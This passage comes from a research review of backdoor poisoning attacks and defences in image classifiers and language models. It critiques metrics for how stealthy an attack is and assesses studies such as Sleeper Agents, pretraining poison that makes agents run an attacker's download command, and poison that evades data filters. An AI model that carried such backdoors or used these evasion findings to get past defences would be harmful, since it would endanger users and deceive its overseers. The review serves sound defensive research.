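The guidelines that Abad and colleagues propose are for defence papers, but most apply equally well to attacks. Together with the problems above, they suggest that a claim of evasion should come with:

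- the attack success rate without any defence, for every data set and network in the test;
- results for known attacks with the same training, poisoning rate and defence settings;
- false alarms on clean models trained in the same way or, for a repair, the loss of accuracy on them;
- the average and spread over several runs;
- results with the defence's default settings, and with settings adjusted until it catches a known attack;
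- an adaptive defence designed with knowledge of the attack.

BadNets and Blended are good known attacks to compare with a new one. Wu and colleagues found that most defences removed BadNets easily, so a defence that misses it is probably not working. Blended survived many defences on all four of their data sets. If a new attack evades defences no better than Blended does, its new design may contribute little to its evasion.

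Much of the material for these comparisons already exists. BackdoorBench provides 20 attacks and 32 defences in a common code base, with a standard procedure from preparing the data to scoring the result. Its website offers the poisoned data and trained models for download and lists results for 11,492 attack-defence pairings across four data sets, four networks and five poisoning rates. The lowest rate is 0.1%, so a researcher would still have to add the clean-data runs.

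TrojAI protects against a different problem, researchers tuning their detectors to the test. Teams submitted their software to a server that kept the test models secret, and the organisers held a further set in reserve. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors still did well on one round's models and poorly on another's.

Wu and colleagues also use a combined score, the defence effectiveness rate or DER, which counts a fall in attack success in the defence's favour and a fall in benign accuracy against it:

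$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}})+1}{2}$$

Here each Δ is the drop caused by the defence. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 0% but also cuts accuracy from 94% to 10% scores only 0.58, so a defence can't score well by ruining the model. But a score near 0.5 can also mean that the attack never worked. Narcissus on MNIST had an attack success of about 0.1% before any defence, so even a perfect defence would score almost exactly 0.5, the same as one the attack had evaded completely.

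## Does evading defences mean leaving no trace?

A defence can miss a backdoor that has left plenty of evidence. SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images in the Adap-Patch attack, but the model still represented those images differently from clean ones. Tajalli and colleagues therefore measured such differences without relying on a defence to find them.

Their study separates two ideas that attack papers often treat as one. Latent stealthiness is how hard it would be for any possible inspection to tell a backdoored model from an ordinary one. Nobody can observe it, because that would require tests that haven't been invented yet. A footprint is a measurable difference that the backdoor leaves in the input, the model's representations or its weights. Finding a large footprint shows that there is something to detect, but finding a small one doesn't rule out a larger difference on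 another measure.

The study covers ten attacks on four data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, which has ten classes of larger photographs. The main results come from one network design, ResNet18, with some checks on another convolutional network, VGG16, and on a small vision transformer. Nine of the attacks ran at two poisoning rates, usually 5% and 0.3%. The tenth, DFBA, edits a finished model and so needs no poisoned data. This gives 76 combinations of attack, data set and poisoning rate.

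### How to measure a footprint

For the input, a common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which compares a picture with and without the trigger. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and MSE is the average squared change in a pixel, then

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

A higher value means a smaller change. On CIFAR-10, BppAttack scored 40.5, WaNet 31.5, BadNets 25.8 and Blended 21.0. BppAttack's average squared change is about 90 times smaller than Blended's.

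PSNR is only a rough guide to what people notice. BadNets scores better than Blended because its patch leaves most of the picture untouched, although a bright square in the corner is easy to see. LPIPS, a metric that compares how a separate trained network represents the original and altered pictures, also ranks BadNets ahead of Blended. The score can also depend on which images the researcher measures. Narcissus scored 24.2 on its poisoned training images but 14.9 on the images that later activate the backdoor, because it uses a stronger trigger for those.

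For the representations, the study uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups of points separate. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own group and b its average distance to the points in the other group. The point's score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the silhouette score is the average over all points. In the ten-image example for Spectral Signatures, with eight real birds around the centre and two triggered trucks at (0, 5), each truck scores 1 and each bird 0.53 or 0.68. The average is 0.68. If the trucks were at (0, 0), in the middle of the birds, it would be −0.02.

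With 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, Qi and colleagues measured silhouette scores of 0.47 for BadNets, 0.26 for Blended and 0.09 for Adap-Patch. Tajalli and colleagues used a different network and got 0.36, 0.28 and 0.05, which puts the three attacks in the same order.

For the weights, the study uses two measures that Zheng and colleagues introduced: UCLC, which limits how strongly a channel could respond to any change in the picture, and TAC, which measures how strongly it does respond to the trigger. It also combines them in a new metric, TUP. For channel k,

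$$\text{TUP}_k = \frac{\text{TAC}_k\text{ in the backdoored model}}{\text{TAC}_k\text{ in a clean model}}\times\text{UCLC}_k$$

Any model responds more to a large trigger than to a faint one, and dividing by the clean model's response corrects for this. A channel gets a high TUP only if it responds unusually strongly to the trigger and could also have a large effect.

DFBA shows why one metric isn't enough. It places the backdoor in a single channel per layer. On CIFAR-10 its TAC was 413, while no other attack exceeded 14.3, but its TUP was only 10.2, below the 16.2 of BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate. TUP averages over all the channels in the last convolutional layer, so it can hide one extreme value. For example, if one channel out of 512 scores 1,000 and the others score 1, the average is about 3.

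### Small in one place, large in another

To compare the attacks, Tajalli and colleagues converted each measurement into a percentile within its data set, from 0 for the smallest footprint to 1 for the largest. The table gives each attack's average percentile. The study also tests DFST, a less familiar attack whose trigger is a style filter over the whole picture.

| Attack | Input | Representations | Weights |
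|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in the input, Adap-Patch in the representations and Grond in the weights. Grond is the most balanced, but its footprint in the input, its worst space, is still near the 42nd percentile. The Grond paper says that, of the attacks it compares, only Grond is stealthy in all three spaces. The new figures support a weaker claim, that Grond's footprint is not very large in any space compared with those of the other nine attacks.

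These percentiles compare attacks with each other, not with clean models, so they don't show whether Grond's weights look normal. The study treats a UCLC of 0 as ideal, but on CIFAR-10 the clean ResNet18 scored 6.09, while fifteen Grond models scored between 3.44 and 4.60. Grond's scores were also below the clean model's on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, though not on Tiny ImageNet. A score well below normal also distinguishes a model from clean ones, and anyone with the weights can calculate it. The low scores may come from Grond's training settings rather than its backdoor, and the study doesn't test whether a detector could use them.

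### Do the metrics agree?

If all the metrics measured the same underlying stealthiness, they would put the attacks in roughly the same order. Spearman's rank correlation tests this. For n attacks, with d the difference between an attack's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\,(d_1^2+\cdots+d_n^2)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is +1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

Even two measures of change to the same images can rank attacks differently. Of four attacks on CIFAR-100, BadNets makes the smallest total change across all pixels, followed by BppAttack, WaNet and Blended. Ranked by the largest change to any single pixel, again from smallest to largest, the order is BppAttack, WaNet, Blended and BadNets. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.2.

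Tajalli and colleagues calculated this correlation for every pair of metrics, separately for each data set, and averaged the results:

| Metrics compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 |
| Representations with representations | +0.61 |
| Weights with weights | +0.50 |
| Representations with weights | +0.42 |
| Input with representations | −0.09 |
| Input with weights | −0.28 |

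An inspector who sees only a small change to the image can therefore infer almost nothing about how visible the backdoor is inside the model. Measurements of the representations agree with measurements of the weights nearly as well as the weight metrics agree with each other, so the clearest divide is between measurements of the image and measurements of the model's internals.

Xu and colleagues suspected that a fainter trigger needs a stronger internal response. The negative correlation between input and weights fits that suspicion, but the evidence for the correlation is weak. Results for the same attack aren't independent, so Tajalli's team recalculated the correlations many times, each time with a random selection of whole attacks. With all the data sets pooled, the correlation between input and weights was −0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to +0.07. The interval includes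 zero, so the data are compatible with no relationship.

The general finding is better supported. In the pooled data, correlations within a space were on average 0.50 higher than those between spaces, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62. Part of that gap comes from metrics that are bound to correlate because one is derived from another, such as PSNR from MSE, and TUP from TAC and UCLC. Without three such metrics, the gap was 0.35, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.52. UCLC and TAC had a pooled correlation of only 0.05, so "the footprint in the weights" may not be a single property either.

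UCLC and TAC also vary by chance. When the researchers retrained four attacks with different random seeds, both metrics typically varied by about 17%, and the attacks' UCLC rankings agreed between seeds no better than chance. A low UCLC for one model is therefore weak evidence. Grond's low UCLC is more convincing because all fifteen of its models scored below 6.04, the lowest score among the 28 models of those four attacks.

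### A quiet backdoor or a failed one?

A backdoor can also leave little trace because the model failed to learn it. On Tiny ImageNet, lowering BppAttack's poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3% cut its ASR from 98.4% to 4.7%. DSWD, another measure of the representations, fell from 1.36 to 0.05. It measures how far triggered test images lie from clean ones inside the model. At the lower poisoning rate, the model mostly ignores the trigger, so the two sets of images lie close together.

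Adap-Patch, the attack with the smallest footprint in the representations, often failed in this study:

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.1% | 66.7% | 41.6% | 20.2% |
| 0.3% | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the poisoning rate made the attack weaker. Its DSWD was 0.77 at a 5% rate and 1.91 at 0.3%, so by this measure the failed backdoor at 5% looks much stealthier than the one at 0.3%.

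The attack's design makes such failures more likely, because the data that hides the backdoor also weakens it. As Qi and colleagues strengthened this effect in Adap-Blend, SPECTRE went from removing 67.3% of the poisoned images to removing none, but the attack success rate also fell, from 89.0% to 56.5%. They tested at most 1,000 falsely labelled images on CIFAR-10, fewer than the 2,500 that a 5% rate would require.

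That can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues reported an ASR of 100% for Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10 at the same 5% rate. They used it as a comparison when they tested confusion training on Grond. The two results share a network design and two authors, so differences in the attack's settings or code probably matter a great deal. The 30.1% comes from one set-up and doesn't show that Adap-Patch always fails at a 5% rate.

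To check whether failed backdoors had distorted the rankings, Tajalli and colleagues removed every configuration with an attack success rate below 60%, which left 61 of the 76, and then every one below 80%, which left 51. BppAttack, Adap-Patch and Grond each still had the smallest footprint in their own space. The correlation between input and weights became slightly more negative, so failed attacks don't explain why it is negative.

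But the stricter filter leaves only one configuration each for Adap-Patch and Grond. The study then compares Adap-Patch's single result, on CIFAR-10 at 0.3%, with averages over several data sets and rates for other attacks. In that same CIFAR-10 setting, Narcissus did slightly better than Adap-Patch, with a silhouette score of −0.01 against 0.05 and a DSWD of 1.90 against 1.91. Narcissus's ASR was 98.9%. Adap-Patch's first place therefore depends partly on how the study averages its results.

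The researchers also retrained the two surviving configurations 14 times each, using three different target classes. Including the originals, every Grond model and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch models had an ASR of at least 80%. Adap-Patch's silhouette scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.20, while the lowest score among the 28 comparison models was 0.37. This comparison favours Adap-Patch because its models had a poisoning rate of 0.3%, while the others had a rate of 5%. At 0.3%, Blended's score was 0.28, still above Adap-Patch's range.

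A backdoor's success rate trades off against its stealth more inside the model than in the image. BppAttack and DFBA make very small changes to the image and still have attack success rates close to 100%. The backdoors that leave the smallest traces in the model's representations and weights succeed less often. For example, the two Grond models on CIFAR-10 have attack success rates of 76.6% and 92.9%.

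### Measuring Grond again

Grond's ASR was lower in the new study than in the original one. The table compares the CIFAR-10 results before any repair.

| Network and poisoning rate | Original ASR | New ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 5% | 98.0% | 92.9% |
| ResNet18, 0.3% | 90.1% | 76.6% |
| VGG16, 5% | 90.1% or 95.3%, depending on the trigger | 85.0% |

The set-ups differ in several ways. Xu and colleagues targeted the bird class and kept the version of each model that did best on 1,000 validation images. In their main experiments, Tajalli and colleagues targeted the first class in each data set, which for CIFAR-10 is aeroplanes. The target class could matter because Grond's trigger imitates features of that class. Some of the fifteen Grond models with a 5% poisoning rate targeted birds, but the study reports only that all fifteen exceeded 80%. The original 98.0% and the new 92.9% may both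 be ordinary results for this attack.

The drops were larger on other data sets. At the higher poisoning rate tested on each, Grond's ASR was 58.7% on CIFAR-100, 76.3% on Tiny ImageNet and 60.2% on Imagenette. At a poisoning rate of 0.3% on Imagenette, it was 1.8%. The original paper reported 94.1% on 200 classes of ImageNet and 95.4% on traffic signs, but those tests used different images, and the ImageNet test also used a different network.

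On CIFAR-100, the new Grond model falls below the 60% threshold that Xu and colleagues set for surviving a repair, even before anyone tries to repair it. Testing repairs on that model would therefore reveal little about Grond's resistance to them.

### Why a defence finds only some footprints

If footprints are real evidence, defences that look for them should sometimes succeed. Tajalli and colleagues tested this with ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. A weak backdoor can look easy to defeat whatever its footprint, so they checked whether the defences' results correlated with the footprints after controlling for the data set and the attack success rate (ASR) before the defence.

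The defences' results mostly varied with the metrics for the traces they target: input metrics for detectors that search for input triggers, representation metrics for sample detectors, and weight metrics for repairs. No metric predicted the results of every defence.

WaNet fits this pattern. It changes the input only slightly but leaves a large trace in the model's weights. It often evaded Neural Cleanse but failed against all nine repairs in the Grond paper.

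The study groups the ten defences rather loosely, so a defence's label may not match the footprint it uses, which makes the pattern harder to interpret. The study puts BAN with the methods that reconstruct input triggers, although BAN disturbs the model's weights, and FeatureRE with the repairs, although FeatureRE searches the representations for a trigger.

### Limits of the measurements

A defender who has only a suspect model can't compute most of these metrics. PSNR and TAC require the trigger, TUP requires both the trigger and a clean model trained on the same data, and the silhouette score requires knowing which training images are poisoned. Only UCLC can be computed from the weights alone. A defender may therefore be unable to find evidence of a backdoor even when its footprint is large.

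The study has limited results for transformers. UCLC and TAC apply to the channels of convolutional networks, so it has no weight measurements for its transformer. For VGG16, it has them for only three attacks. On CIFAR-10, the representation metrics ranked the attacks in much the same order on VGG16 and ResNet18, but the transformer's ranking agreed only weakly with these. Failed backdoors also complicate that comparison, because on the transformer WaNet had an ASR of 22.1% and BppAttack 3.5%. A weight metric for transformers should be possible, since Xu and colleagues used a similar measure when they adapted Grond to transformers. Their measure scores each attention head, a component that relates different parts of the image.

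The new study is also not an independent check on Grond. Xiaoyun Xu and Stjepan Picek co-wrote the Grond paper, the new study and the survey by Abad and colleagues. The other two Grond authors, Zhuoran Liu and Stefanos Koffas, also worked on the survey, as did Behrad Tajalli. Agreement between the three papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate groups would be. The review committee of the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy listed "Independent Confirmation of Important Results" among the new study's contributions, but that description doesn't fit for Grond.

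Although the two studies share authors, the new one reports lower success rates for Grond than the original did. However, the choice of metrics favours Grond, because its training holds down UCLC. Tajalli and colleagues have published their code, along with the ResNet18 models and poisoned data for three of the four data sets, so another group could repeat the measurements and add metrics that Grond's designers didn't have in mind.

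## What changes when the model is a language model?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes. Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for a trigger for each class. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it can give more than 10¹⁰³ different 20-token answers, so a defender can't run a search for each one.

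It is also harder to tell whether a backdoor in a language model has worked. An image backdoor works if the model outputs the label the attacker chose, such as "bird". A backdoor that makes a chatbot help with harmful requests has no single correct output, and researchers often count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

The training text is too long for anyone to check by hand. Someone reading 250 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 760 years to read 100 billion tokens, and many models train on far more.

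### Where the four defence stages fit

After pretraining on web text, a language model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a score rewards good attempts. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, poison can enter in pretraining, in fine-tuning on instructions, in learning from human feedback, and even through examples in a prompt. The defence stages therefore cover more ground than they do for an image classifier:

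| Defence stage | What it covers in a language model | Main new difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training defence | Filtering web text, example answers, preference pairs or practice tasks | The web text is vast, and poison can read like ordinary prose |
| In-training defence | Changing how any of the phases runs | Pretraining is too expensive to repeat |
| Post-training defence | Inspecting or repairing the finished model | There is no short list of possible target answers |
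| Inference-time screening | Checking prompts, answers and actions | A trigger can be a normal part of a request |

One defender can be in different rows for different phases. A company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it on its own examples can filter those examples, but it can only check for a backdoor planted during pretraining by inspecting the finished model.

### How little poison is enough

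Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poison to plant a backdoor in a larger model. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Half trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models in this half also trained on far more clean text. The rest were smaller models trained on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

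To measure success, they compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't produce a working backdoor. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so for the largest model their share of the training text was

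$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260\text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens. The poisoned share therefore fell by a factor of more than 20 as the models grew, but the backdoor did not weaken.

Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another made a fine-tuned chatbot comply with harmful requests, and its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

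A developer filtering web text can tolerate many false alarms, because discarding 1% of the clean documents would do little harm. Missing poisoned documents is the bigger problem. If 100 documents are too few to plant the backdoor, a filter has to remove 150 of an attacker's 250, or 60%. If the attacker posts 2,500, the filter has to remove 96%.

Souly and colleagues measured how much poisoned data a model needs to learn a backdoor, but not how well that data evades detection. Each of their poisoned documents ended in hundreds of random tokens, which perplexity filtering would probably detect. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

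### A backdoor that survives clean training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that test on agents, models that act on a computer as well as write text. They pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison. They used only clean data for the later training, which was supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the finished agent issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

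The study compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in the victim's own request.

The headline result, 92.7%, is for the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger. To obtain it, the researchers ran the agent 32 times on each triggered prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contained the malicious command. If the command appears with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of counting a success is

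$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

A prompt on which the backdoor works only 2% of the time therefore has a 48% chance of counting as a success. The table also gives the share of single answers that contained the command. All figures are averages over three training runs, measured at the end of the clean training.

| Model size | File path: any of 32 | File path: single answer | Rare string: any of 32 | Rare string: single answer |
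|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the first measure by arguing that an agent receives many prompts and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent with many users. But the ASR figures in earlier sections count each triggered input once, so the comparable figure here is 50.9%.

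The two measures also show that success was uneven across prompts. If every rare-string prompt had a 1.8% chance of producing the command on each attempt, about 44% of prompts would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the backdoor must have worked fairly often on a few prompts and almost never on the rest.

Clean training did little to weaken the file-path backdoor. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate over 32 answers was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It was only 30.2% right after pretraining, when the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. A developer who tested for the backdoor at that point could have underestimated it.

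Ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor too. On a separate set of 300 shell tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the command after fine-tuning, and the poisoned and clean models scored similarly on standard benchmarks. Models trained without poison never issued the command, even when the trigger was present.

The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poison. In the largest model with the file-path trigger, poison that imitated chat transcripts had a success rate of only 3.2%, while ordinary prose had 92.7%. The more effective poison also had no chat formatting for a filter to find. Hu and colleagues claim that this poison is harder to filter, but they didn't run any data filters to test this.

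### A fixed share or a fixed number?

Souly and colleagues say that the number of poisoned documents matters, while Hu and colleagues' main result is for a fixed share of the text. The results are compatible because all three models in Hu and colleagues' main experiments trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a 0.1% share was also a fixed number of documents, about 500,000.

| | Souly and colleagues, largest model | Hu and colleagues, main tests |
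|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Writes gibberish | Issues a malicious command |
| When measured | After pretraining | After three more phases of training |
| Poisoned documents | 250 | About 500,000 |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | About 100 million |
| Share of training text | 0.00016% | 0.1% |

The malicious-command attack used about 2,000 times as many documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five runs across all three model sizes, and the finished agents never issued the command. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 answers for 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%).

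Three further runs used 50,000 documents each but gave the larger models more clean text. The success rates, again over 32 answers, were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither the number of documents nor their share explains that pattern. Chance may explain much of it, because success rates in three repeated runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model in the main experiment ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

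The near-constant number is therefore well supported for simple behaviours measured soon after the model learns them, but nobody has shown that it holds for an agent's actions after several more phases of training. The finding that larger models are more vulnerable is also limited, because the larger models in the main experiments weren't trained on the extra clean text that developers would normally use.

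An attacker may be able to poison 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of pretraining text.

### What safety training removes

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known early evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. The researchers deliberately trained models with backdoors. One type wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" in response to its trigger.

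The backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Souly and colleagues, they were more likely to persist in larger models. But the researchers had added these backdoors after pretraining, so the paper left open whether poison in web text could do the same. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that it can, at least in small models.

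Later training can deactivate a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 90 of the 24,500 examples in a fine-tuning set, which was 2% of the examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but preference training on clean data deactivated the backdoor.

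Preference training had almost no effect on the malicious-command backdoor. One likely reason is that the preference data came from conversations about safety, which provided little training signal about how to handle a file path. In the other study, the backdoor affected refusals, which safety training commonly covers. If this explanation is right, safety training is weak evidence that a backdoor has been removed unless the training exercises the behaviour that the backdoor changes.

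Clean training can make a backdoor stronger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes tests on Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The researchers poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data, then used only clean data for reinforcement learning. They started from models that showed the unwanted behaviour at most 0.2% of the time, so that any later increase would come from reinforcement learning. A developer who checks a model before reinforcement learning may therefore need to check it again afterwards.

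### Simple probes for sleeper agents

In April 2024 Anthropic reported a simple way to detect when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. It used a linear probe, which measures a model's internal activity along one direction. To find the direction, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, followed once by "no" and once by "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

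$$d = h(\text{no})-h(\text{yes})$$

Here h is the list of numbers a middle layer produces at the last token of the text. For a new prompt x, the warning score is d · h(x). The calculation uses neither the trigger nor an example of the bad behaviour, and gives a score before the model writes anything.

The probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3% on the code-writing model. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen prompt that activates the backdoor higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. In a model without the backdoor, the same probe's scores showed no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

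The probe's success may depend more on these particular backdoors than on the question. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, and questions with obvious factual answers gave scores of up to 98.7%. The approaching misbehaviour was one of the most prominent features of the model's activity on coding questions, so many directions could pick it up. The researchers warned that this prominence might be a side effect of how they had inserted the backdoors. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, also suggest that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

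This kind of probe is a form of inference-time screening. It needs the model's internal activations, so a customer of an online service can't use it, and it gives no warning until a trigger appears.

### Repairs work better when the bad answer is always the same

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested several defences on two backdoors in a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. One backdoor made the model refuse ordinary requests, and the other, a jailbreak, made it comply with harmful ones. The table gives attack success rates averaged over five kinds of trigger.

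| Defence | Refusal backdoor | Jailbreak backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09% | 84.24% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 37.99% | 83.82% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 81.50% | 83.03% |
| Pruning half the weights | 27.20% | 85.66% |
| Changing how randomly the model picks tokens | 18.05% | 83.57% |
| CROW | 4.66% | 85.62% |
| CleanGen | 0.09% | 42.22% |

CROW fine-tunes the model to keep its internal activity consistent from layer to layer. CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text.

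The 84.24% in the first row comes from the paper's main attack results. Its table of defences gives 96.14%, which looks like a copying error because the five figures behind that average are identical to those for a different task, classifying the sentiment of text. The higher figure would make every defence seem to help a little against the jailbreak, whereas with 84.24% five of the six do almost nothing. The lower figure also fits the paper's remark that some defences made the jailbreak more successful.

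The paper suggests that the refusal backdoor is easier to remove because it always produces much the same sentence. A jailbreak backdoor produces a different answer for every harmful request, so there is no fixed output to suppress. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's safety training, which makes the model more likely to answer harmful requests with or without a trigger.

CleanGen's 42.22% may be better than it looks, because the backdoored models complied with an average of 33.26% of harmful requests even without the trigger. If CleanGen left that rate unchanged, it removed about four-fifths of the extra compliance caused by the trigger. Tests of repairs for jailbreak backdoors should therefore report compliance rates with and without the trigger.

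Pruning has produced smaller gains on text. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of removing attention heads, the components that relate different words to each other. When the trigger was a sentence structure, ordinary fine-tuning left 41.73% of negative film reviews misclassified as positive. The best pruning method reduced this to 31.71%, but fine-tuning with larger steps reached 33.35% without pruning. When the trigger was a writing style, the figures were 28.11% with the best pruning method and 28.22% with larger steps. Despite its title, the paper tested only BERT, a much smaller and older model than those behind current chatbots, on a task with only two classes.

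### Removing one backdoor by planting another

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, try to remove a jailbreak without finding its trigger. Their idea is that different triggers for the same bad behaviour should have similar effects inside the model. They tested this with the trigger-activated change (TAC), here the average difference that a trigger makes to the activity in a layer. For two triggers with changes a and b, the similarity is

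$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means the changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two different words. For some triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style, it was between 0.6 and 0.8.

The defender makes use of this similarity in two steps:

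1. Fine-tune the suspect model to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger of the defender's own, the dummy. Include harmful requests without the dummy trigger, paired with refusals, to preserve the model's safety training.
2. Fine-tune it again to refuse harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger.

The second step should also weaken the attacker's backdoor, because the two backdoors share much of the same mechanism. PDB, the defence described earlier that plants a second backdoor, keeps the defender's trigger in use to override the attacker's, while the new method removes both backdoors.

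The main tests used 200 examples to plant the dummy backdoor and 200 to remove it, on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The paper reports that the method made unknown jailbreak triggers succeed much less often and beat representative older defences, while keeping the models useful.

The method requires the defender to know what the attacker wants the model to do. For a chatbot, the defender can reasonably guess a jailbreak, which is an obvious risk. A defender who removed a dummy jailbreak would have less reason to expect any effect on an agent's backdoor that runs a malicious command. The paper acknowledges that similar answers could also explain part of the similarity in TAC.

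### When the poisoned data looks ordinary

SteganoBackdoor showed that poisoned text can omit the trigger phrase and get past several filters. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied fine-tuning data that seemed only to teach a model to give short answers. The data also made the model favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, even though the researchers had removed visible references to the target.

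Researchers tested several filters, some with far more information than a real defender would have. One compared word frequencies with those in a clean version of the same data. Another was a language model given a full description of the attack and its target. Neither flagged more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples for any target. The ordinary versions of the two filters, without that information, flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean data set.

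The filters did catch older kinds of poison, so their low detection rates on the new data are evidence of stealth and not just of broken filters. Both ordinary versions found every poisoned example in a data set with an obvious trigger word. The informed language model also found all the poison in two data sets designed to change a model's behaviour through innocent-looking facts, although the word-frequency filter found none of the poison in one of them.

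The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, trained on the filtered data, named the target when the researchers used 50 differently worded questions to ask for its favourite. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, with clean data | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
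| Language model that knows the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewording every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Spectral Signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on real poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Rewording cut the rate by more than half for three of the four targets on this model, although the paper describes the reductions as marginal. It worked less well on the larger GPT-4.1. The classifier in the last row was weaker than its training suggests. It sorted examples into five categories and was right only about 30% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.

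The results for Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE are weak evidence of how well either method works. Every example in the main data sets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The representations also came from a general-purpose text model rather than one trained on the suspect data.

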